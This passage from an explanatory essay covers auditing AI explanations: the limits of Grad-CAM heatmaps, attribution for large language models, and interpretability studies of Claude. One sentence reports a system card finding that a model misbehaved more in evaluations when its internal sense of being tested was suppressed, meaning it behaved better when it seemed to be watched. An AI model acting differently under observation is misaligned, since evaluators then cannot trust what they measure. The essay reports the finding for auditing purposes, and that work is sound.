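A company therefore cannot meet these requirements just by adding Grad-CAM to its model, and the auditor has to argue that the chosen method suits the purpose. For the factory's classifier, the number of missed defects would be stronger evidence than any heatmap.

### Frontier language models

Attribution is harder to define for large language models. Sarpong and Commey list it as an open problem, because the output is a sequence and the explanation could refer to tokens, sentences or documents. Gradient methods also take a great deal of compute for models with a trillion parameters.

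Anthropic's two studies of attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku used attention patterns as a starting point for experiments, not as explanations, and neither relied on a heatmap of average attention.

These studies examined a model from 2024 and do not show which tools developers use before each release. As one example from a release, Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model misbehaved more often in some evaluations when researchers suppressed internal representations related to being tested. As in the watermark audit, the evidence came from making a change and measuring how the model then behaved.
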